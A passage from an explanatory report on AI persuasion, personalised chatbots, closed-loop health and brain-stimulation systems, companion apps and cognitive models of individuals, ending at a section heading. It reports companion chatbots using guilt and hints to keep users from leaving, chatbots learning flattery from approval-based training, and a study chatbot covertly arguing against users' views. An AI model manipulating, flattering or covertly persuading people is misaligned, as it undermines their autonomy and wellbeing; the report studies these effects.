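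Other results are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile, in seven small studies with 1,788 people altogether. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some research in this field asks people how effective a message seems, not whether it changed their beliefs, and the two can differ. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

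An appeal tailored to the wrong kind of person can also work less well than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst in both, while correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one.

### Model size, training and facts

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information: putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations labelled with such details, and using the details to choose between possible replies. Across the three methods, personalization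 added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.32 |
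| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 |

The researchers applied the search described earlier for messages and images to replies in a conversation. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion, then generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This worked well on open models but much less well on commercial ones, where it added about 0.6 points. It also made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so building an effective persuader doesn't require a large company's resources.

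The benefit of model size is less certain than the table suggests. Larger models were clearly more persuasive among those the researchers had trained in the same way, but not among commercial models, whose training differs. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had tested single written messages from 24 models on 25,982 participants and found sharply diminishing returns to size.

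Most of these improvements seem to work by adding facts to the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this further in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by setting AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

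Message length may explain why Salvi and colleagues found a larger benefit from personal facts. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which leaves room for only one argument, so the choice of argument matters a great deal. A message with room for 37 claims is likely to include something that appeals to almost anybody. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

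The estimate of 0.43 is also limited to models that had only a person's opinion, a short explanation and some demographic details. A richer profile, such as one that included years of private messages, might add more. A chatbot without a profile also adapts to a person by answering the objections they raise. This may explain some of the advantage of conversation over a written message, although Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation.

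### Accuracy

The factual claims that make AI persuasive are often wrong. Across the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

These models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from lying. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. But in the contest with human experts, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

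A model can also be less accurate when it argues for one side than for the other. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread more falsehoods for one side than for the other, even when instructed to be truthful, because they have more information about some subjects than others.

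### How long the effects last

Persuasion by AI partly fades within about a month. In the 2025 experiments, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change one month after talking to GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues similarly found that about a third remained after more than a month.

In the longest follow-up, from the contest with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the 0.43 points from personal information faded at the same rate as the AI's overall effect, about 0.06 points would remain. A campaign could avoid most of this loss by holding its conversations in the last week before a vote.

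### From opinions to actions

Nearly all these experiments measured opinions, so their findings about tailoring may not apply to behaviour such as voting, buying or donating. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The two experiments involved 14,779 people in total, and in the second, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the models to provide information about the issue was among the best approaches for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures.

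The same experiments suggest that personal data could also help a campaign choose whom to contact and what to ask of them, even if nobody can improve the wording for each individual. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign that knows who already agrees can ask those people to act and direct its arguments at the others.

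### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these studies, researchers paid people to have a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters entered the experiment after using it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Some users of an unmodified version had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

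The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten users of the persuasive version never came across the topic, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions to encourage it. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the arguments heard them more than twice as often as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

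Users of the persuasive version were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably have more effect but also be easier to catch. The experiment could underestimate or overestimate how much such a chatbot changes opinions. Users knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which may have put them on guard, but the researchers had picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change.

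### Small averages and vulnerable people

These results support the view that fears of personalised persuasion are overblown. The most precise estimate of what personal data adds is less than half a point, and people seldom discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Even when people do talk to a chatbot about politics, it may not be unusually persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds.

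The opposing argument is that small effects add up. If a 0.43-point shift on an opinion scale changed 0.43% of votes, which nobody has shown, tailoring would change 4,300 votes for every million people who had the conversation, more than the margin in some elections. But conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so reaching a million people would take 150,000 hours of voters' attention. Getting that attention looks like a bigger obstacle in an election than knowing enough about voters to tailor the messages. An opponent could use the same methods too.

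A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everybody moved slightly, or that one person in a hundred moved 43 points and the rest not at all. The main experiments recruited members of the public or paid survey-takers, not people who are confused, desperate or emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Someone running a scam needs only a few victims, and an operation like GoLaxy's concentrates on a few thousand influential accounts. Matz and colleagues gave the example of showing casino advertisements to people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. The harm would come from knowing whom to target, since the advertisement itself could be the same one everybody else sees.

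## Systems that follow a person's state and respond over time

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far tested a single message or conversation. A phone app can instead try one thing today, measure how the person reacts and try another tomorrow. In such a closed loop, a decision rule chooses each action based on the latest estimate of the person's state.

The rule needs a goal. Suppose that an app correctly estimates that Diego is lonely one evening, and that it predicts these results for three possible actions:

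| Action | Change in his mood tomorrow, out of 100 | Minutes in the app | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest that he call his sister | +4 | 1 | $0 |
| Start a long conversation | +1 | 40 | $0.10 |
| Offer a paid upgrade | −1 | 5 | $0.60 |

An app designed for recovery would suggest the call, one designed for engagement would start the conversation, and one designed for sales would offer the upgrade. All three use the same estimate of Diego's state, and a more accurate estimate would make each better at what it was designed to do, whether or not that is good for him.

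Developers can also train an app toward a goal they didn't intend. An app records minutes and purchases automatically, but finding out whether Diego is recovering takes weeks and requires asking him. A team that wants him to recover may therefore train the app to increase daily use, assuming that people keep using what helps them. Like the recommender that learns what tired people watch, the app can learn what keeps Diego using it even if it mislabels his mood, as software often does.

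### Health apps that choose the moment

A "just-in-time adaptive intervention" is a health programme that uses continuous data from a phone or wearable to offer support when a person seems to need it and can act on it, as *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* explains. It might suggest a walk to someone who has been sitting for hours.

An ordinary trial, which gives the app to half the participants, can show whether the app works but not whether a particular kind of message does. Researchers therefore use micro-randomised trials, which *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* describes. The software randomises each participant over and over, deciding by chance at each possible moment whether to send a message. The researchers then calculate:

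effect = average outcome after a message − average outcome after no message

They count only moments when the person was available to receive one. Because both kinds of moment come from the same people, lasting differences between people mostly cancel out.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, is a well-known example. In its first trial, 37 adults used it for 42 days, and the software made up to five random decisions a day for each of them, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. That allows for up to 7,770 decisions in total. The app sent nothing if its sensors showed the person was already walking.

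Predrag Klasnja and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported in 2019 that a suggestion added 35 steps on average over the next half hour, a 14% increase that fell just short of statistical significance. The increase was 66% at the start of the study but soon faded. *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)* suggests that people found the messages more useful than annoying at first, but that this changed as the messages kept coming.

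A rule that maximises steps over the next half hour would send a message whenever the predicted gain was above zero, even if doing so made people less likely to respond to later messages. A follow-up study, HeartSteps II, was planned to run for a year with 96 sedentary, overweight but otherwise healthy adults, partly to develop algorithms that learn when each person benefits from a message.

Like other micro-randomised trials, the blood pressure study used short-term outcomes that researchers expect to lead to a long-term benefit. It sent patients with hypertension prompts to exercise and choose food with less salt. Short-term changes, such as extra steps in the next half hour, don't necessarily improve anyone's health. Checking whether they do requires following people for much longer and comparing them with people who don't have the app.

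### Brain stimulation that adjusts itself

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain. Doctors use it to treat the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. A conventional device stimulates at the same strength all day, although symptoms change as each dose of medicine takes effect and wears off. An adaptive device also records brain activity and adjusts the strength in response.

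The usual signal is beta activity, a rhythm that tends to be stronger when the medicine has worn off. In "dual threshold" mode, the device increases stimulation when beta activity is above an upper limit, reduces it when beta activity is below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps it unchanged. "Single threshold" mode responds faster, to individual bursts of beta activity.

The largest trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who already had conventional stimulation, 40 of whom took part in a follow-up of about ten months, according to the review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. Medtronic, which makes the device, reports that patients had 1.3 more hours a day of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements in dual threshold mode, and 0.6 more in single threshold mode. A conference abstract, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*,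 describes the results more cautiously but adds that 98% of participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

Patients in the long-term phase knew which treatment they were getting, and expectations can affect Parkinson's symptoms. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) notes that these patients were already stable on conventional stimulation, so the results may not apply to people for whom conventional stimulation works badly.

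Blinded evidence is encouraging but comes from very few people. In a four-person trial by Carina Oehrn and colleagues, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, adaptive stimulation improved movement and quality of life compared with carefully adjusted standard stimulation. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, eight patients who knew which treatment they were receiving reported better well-being on average, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three. Electrical interference sometimes caused the device to adjust stimulation wrongly, which is a risk for any system that responds to a noisy signal.

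European and American regulators approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in early 2025. Closed-loop stimulation has a longer record in epilepsy, where an implant detects the start of a seizure and sends a pulse to stop it. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* describes a long-term study in which seizures fell by about 44% after one year and 75% by the ninth.

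### Stimulation for depression

Depression is harder to treat this way because it has no equally well-established brain signal, and even conventional stimulation has given mixed results. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that some small studies found large improvements, but researchers stopped two larger trials early because stimulated patients were doing no better than the control groups. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* describes a more recent trial with 26 patients, in which half responded and 35% went into remission, but during a phase when everyone knew they were receiving stimulation.

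The results may be mixed because patients differ in where and when they need stimulation. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes an attempt to personalise both for one woman with severe depression. Researchers found a pattern of fast activity in her amygdala that accompanied her symptoms. They implanted a device that stimulated another region, the ventral striatum, whenever the pattern appeared. Her depression lifted quickly and stayed in remission.

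A single case can't separate the effect of the loop from the effects of stimulation, expectation and close attention from doctors. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found only five studies of this approach for any psychiatric illness, each with one to five participants. An ongoing trial described in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* compares closed-loop stimulation with stimulation at fixed intervals. Each patient receives both, without knowing which they are getting at a given time, so the trial should help show whether the loop adds any benefit.

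Patients differ in how they say stimulation affects their sense of self. The woman with the amygdala signal, who spoke publicly as Sarah, said the device had let her return to her best self. But when Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients for a 2006 study of conventional stimulation, about two thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery, even though their movement had improved. Some of this feeling may come from suddenly recovering from a long illness. An adaptive device for depression could make the experience more confusing, because it responds to changes in mood that the patient might otherwise regard as their own. Somebody also has to decide how much sadness the device should leave untreated, such as after a death in the family.

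### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Social media feeds influence mood with much less effort and reach far more people. In a study published in 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues altered the feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. The software randomly left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users, and posts containing negative words for others. The researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

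People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. Counting words is also a poor measure of feeling, since people may match the tone of what they just read.

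The experiment caused an outcry mainly because Facebook hadn't told users about it. The company treated users' agreement to its general data policy as consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern. The experiment's filter ran for a week and didn't respond to users' reactions, so it wasn't a closed loop. An ordinary feed uses clicks and viewing time to choose the next posts, and it runs for years.

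### Companion apps that make it hard to leave

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps by having GPT-4o pose as a user, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded to the goodbye with emotional pressure, in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt or hinted at a secret, and others described physically holding the user back. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so the technology doesn't make such pressure inevitable.

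To test such replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Other tactics had smaller effects.

People stayed after a manipulative farewell out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. About three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to quit the app. A company that measured only session length would still count the tactics as a success.

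The audit doesn't show whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps. A language model might have learned them from fiction or from users' reactions. Flattery is a better-studied example of a harmful habit that a chatbot can learn without anyone intending it.

### How approval can produce flattery

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

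P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. Suppose that a frank answer scores 2.0 points for its quality. A flattering answer scores 1.8 for quality, plus 0.5 because people like to hear that they are right, for a total of 2.3. With these scores, people prefer the flattering answer 57% of the time, but a chatbot trained to get the highest score will give it nearly every time, unless something else in the training prevents this.

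Users seem to prefer chatbots that flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 chatbots on posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a franker chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

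In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Preference training may not be the main cause of flattery, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned from ordinary text and example conversations, their flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

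These results concern small models, and none of the three was learning continuously from a large public's reactions. Example conversations can also include answers from chatbots already trained on preferences, which would bring in users' tastes indirectly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that some tests are misleading because they count how often a model changes its answer, which it may do because the user's opinion sways it strongly or because it was unsure to begin with. Approval therefore seems able to create or increase flattery, but removing it from training wouldn't be enough to prevent flattery.

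### Loneliness, attachment and dependence

A chatbot that gives people what they like in the moment could affect them quite differently over weeks or months. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined this by using software to classify more than 3 million conversations and comparing the results with 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT for practical or neutral purposes, while a small group of heavy users accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations.

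In the accompanying experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship.

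Three other studies compare chatbots with other activities or follow people for longer. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which first-year students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another student or kept a short diary. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a three-week comparison between an AI companion and word games. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of the popular companion app Character.AI, then surveyed them again about a year later.

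| People studied | Benefit | Harm, or lack of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 981 adults using ChatGPT (Fang and colleagues) | Slightly less loneliness after four weeks | Slightly less time with other people; heavier users were lonelier and more dependent |
| 2,028 British adults (Kirk and colleagues) | Better mood just after talking to a warm chatbot | More sadness at parting, and no gain in mental or social health |
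| 296 first-year students (UBC) | Less negative mood than with a diary | No reduction in loneliness, unlike texting a student |
| 183 people in the word-game trial | None overall | None overall |
| 439 Character.AI users who answered both surveys (Zhang and colleagues) | Not found | Continued heavy use went with less contact in person and lower well-being |

The clearest benefit is a temporary improvement in mood. ChatGPT users also became less lonely, but the chatbot may not be the cause, because the experiment had no group without one and the holidays or the season could have had the same effect. Among the students, only those who texted another person became less lonely, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people, so chatbots might do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults.

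The link between heavy use and loneliness is equally hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot but didn't control how long they used them, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Zhang and colleagues took earlier well-being into account, but they measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. The associations were also small, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

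Kirk and colleagues provide stronger evidence of attachment because they assigned the chatbot's warmth at random. People at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet people felt sadder at the end of conversations with the warm versions and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of participants, across all versions, came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

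A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations would therefore choose a warmer chatbot than people prefer after a month. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level.

Most participants in these trials had mild or no measured harms, but trials of ordinary adults are poorly suited to detecting rare disasters. Yang and colleagues mention cases in which people have linked flattering chatbots to delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. Some of these cases led to lawsuits, and such cases have also prompted lawmakers to consider rules for companion chatbots. These cases aren't enough to estimate how often chatbots cause serious harm, but a four-week average doesn't rule it out.

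### Personal agents with memory

Personal agents can act through a person's accounts, so their responses aren't limited to conversation. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots learn what matters to a user and find ways to help without being asked. In one example, a Dot notices a price cut on a television the user has just bought and prepares a refund request.

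OpenAI's Dots agents can keep working after the user closes the app and will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they can also sign in to websites through a password manager. Users have to approve purchases.

Meta's agent, Muse, also launched in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a private agent that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas unprompted. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. But a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

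Memory alone may not make an agent much more influential. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, letting the chatbot use earlier conversations made it no more engaging and had no effect on well-being. But that chatbot could only talk, whereas an agent with access to a person's email and shopping accounts can see what they do after it makes a suggestion, which is much better feedback than a rating.

How a company makes money from its agent will influence what it does with that feedback. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Meta will therefore earn more when Muse suggests a new television than when it advises someone to keep the old one. This doesn't mean that Muse pushes people to buy things, and Meta would lose users if Muse did so too obviously.

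Both products are about three months old, too new for anyone to have studied their long-term effects on spending or well-being. Asking for approval gives users a chance to stop a purchase they don't want. But a company that trained its agent to increase sales could also use the answers to learn which offers a person accepts and at what time of day.

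## How wrong models, accurate models and simulated consent do harm

A personal agent that learns when its user finds it hardest to refuse an offer is dangerous because its model of the user is accurate. Other harms come from inaccurate models, from people trusting a model too much, or from institutions consulting a model instead of the people it represents. Making models more accurate reduces some of these harms and increases others.

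| What causes the harm | Example | Effect of better accuracy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong model | A clinic mistakes a lack of transport for low motivation | Less harm | Errors documented, damage to people mostly inferred |
| Trust in a model | A therapist treats a patient's objection as a symptom | Fewer mistakes, but more trust | Small experiments |
| An accurate model | A betting company identifies its most profitable customers | More harm if the company exploits them | Profiling documented, size of the losses unknown |
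| Asking a model instead of people | A council consults a simulated public | Little change | Products and proposals, few documented cases |

### Errors and stereotypes

A model can be wrong about Diego because its data reflect something other than his state of mind. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that sensor data may reflect a patient's income. For example, someone who goes offline because he can't pay his phone bill might look withdrawn.

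A clinic with little data on a patient may assume that he resembles others of his age or background. Language models tend to exaggerate the differences between such groups. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents did this and also made some answers look nearly universal. Suppose that 55% of older patients want reminders by phone, but a simulation puts the figure at 90%. A clinic that knew the true figure would probably ask each patient, but one that trusted the simulation might phone them all and annoy 45% of them instead of the 10% it expected.

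### Predictions that make themselves true

Bonagiri and colleagues describe how a wrong prediction about Diego could come true. The model predicts that he will drop out of therapy, so his therapist becomes guarded and avoids difficult subjects. Diego notices, loses trust and stops coming. The clinic's records now show a correct prediction, and nobody knows whether he would have stayed if the therapist had remained frank.

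The usual accuracy checks can miss this. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients and its model flags 100 of them as likely to drop out. The table compares three ways of treating the flagged patients. The last column shows the AUC, a common score that gives the probability that the model rates a random patient who left as higher risk than a random patient who stayed, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

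| How therapists treat flagged patients | Flagged patients who stay | Other patients who stay | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like everyone else | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.62 |
| More cautiously | 45 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.69 |
| With extra help | 75 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.54 |

The model scores best when the clinic drives 15 extra patients away and worst when it helps 15 more stay.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that this can happen even in a very simple setting. Their main example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest, which excludes people with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds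 treatment from the patients it would help most. They die sooner, as the model predicted. The example is hypothetical, though doctors do use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating lung cancer patients with a poor outlook.

In Diego's clinic, the model predicted that 40 flagged patients would leave and 55 did, so comparing predicted and actual percentages would reveal a problem. But if the developers then retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 55% and look accurate again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that, in their setting, a model whose percentages are correct both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for choosing treatments. To find out whether a model helps, the clinic has to compare what happens to patients with and without it.

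Companies can also deliberately make their predictions come true. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) points out that internet platforms can change what users do as well as predict it. For example, a platform can tell an advertiser that someone will buy a tent, then keep showing that person tents.

### When the model's account replaces the person's own

Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "epistemic authority shift" for when people come to trust a model's account of a person more than the person's own. Diego's therapist, for instance, might interpret his disagreement with the model as a symptom that the model predicted. Nothing Diego said could then count against the model, because the therapist would take both agreement and disagreement as confirming it.

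People can also defer to a model about their own feelings. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) describes an experiment in which 64 people received feedback from a sensor that measures tiny changes in sweating. The system presented the readings as signs of being "alert and engaged", as signs of being "stressed", or without any interpretation. These labels significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. Some overrode their own view because they believed the system had access to hidden information about their feelings. The study is small and doesn't show how long the effect lasts, but people may defer more readily to something marketed as a model of their mind than to a sweat sensor.

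A model will sometimes be right when the person is wrong. People misjudge their own sleep, and someone in a manic episode may sincerely deny being ill. A therapist can reasonably use a model to question what a patient says, as long as the patient's answer can change the therapist's mind.

When a twin acts for someone, other people may mistake its judgment for that person's. Maya's twin writes in a more conciliatory style than she would choose, and her colleagues take the messages as hers. They may come to see her as agreeable, and the messages may become training data for the next version of the twin. Bonagiri and colleagues note that a better imitation is more useful to Maya but makes this confusion more likely.

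### Accurate models and weak moments

In a British lawsuit, a claimant known as RTM said that Sky Betting and Gaming had tracked him and sent him marketing that fed his compulsive gambling. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, evidence at the trial showed that the company kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer it tracked. It used models to predict customers' behaviour and recorded how they responded to its marketing. The judge described this as something of a continuous feedback loop.

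The company's models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer but never rated his risk high enough for the company to stop marketing to him. The company had set the spending thresholds for stopping so high that a man of his modest means could hardly have reached them, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. Its witnesses accepted that some of its most valuable customers might also be those most at risk of harm.

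The High Court ruled for RTM in 2025, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) because of how the trial judge had defined consent. No court has decided how much of his losses the marketing caused, so the case is better evidence that he was profiled than that the marketing harmed him.

A more accurate model makes exploitation cheaper and harder to notice. Suppose 10,000 of a million people are desperate enough on a given evening to accept a ruinous loan. A lender using a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, like the depression app described earlier, would send the offer to 8,000 of them and to 198,000 other people. If specificity rose to 99.9%, the lender would reach the same 8,000 but only 990 others. People who aren't desperate are the most likely to recognise a bad offer and complain, so journalists and regulators would probably hear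 much less about it. A charity that offers debt advice would benefit from the same improvement, because it could concentrate on people who need help.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) used a mathematical model to study when a platform's better knowledge helps its users. In their model, users slowly learn how good a product is, and some products are "glossy", meaning they seem better than they are. AI lets the platform learn which ones are glossy. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* explains that the platform can use this knowledge to help users or to manipulate them.

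The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. Suppose it earns $1 a day from a good product that a user keeps for a year, and $3 a day from a glossy one that the user abandons once its faults become clear. If the faults take 30 days to become clear, the glossy product earns $90 and the good one $365, so the platform earns more by recommending the good one. If they take 200 days, the glossy product earns $600, so the platform earns more by recommending that instead. In the full model, users also benefit from AI when gloss is short-lived and lose when it is long-lived. This result is about incentives, and isn't evidence of what any particular platform does.

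### Shadow twins and unequal knowledge

A shadow twin is a cognitive model of a person built without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that an employer could use one to estimate whether a worker is interested in joining a union. The model could draw on purchased data, workplace monitoring or information from other people. Safety features in the apps the worker uses won't protect them from a model somebody else built, and they can't correct a model they don't know about.

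Such a model can cost people money even if nobody lies to or manipulates them. Suppose Maya would accept a salary of $50,000 for a new job, and the employer would pay up to $60,000. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might settle on $55,000. An employer who has tested many offers on an accurate twin of Maya can offer $50,000, while she has no model of the employer.

Researchers and courts have documented profiling that people didn't know about, such as GoLaxy's files on politicians. In RTM's case, the trial judge accepted that RTM was astounded to learn how extensively the company had used his behaviour to target him. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) argues that offering a valued service, such as signing in to other websites with a Google or Facebook account, isn't manipulation, but that it can be manipulative if users don't know it enables tracking.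 A covert model that can reliably simulate how one person will react to a new message is still mostly a projection, because today's twins distinguish poorly between individuals.

### Asking the simulation instead of the people

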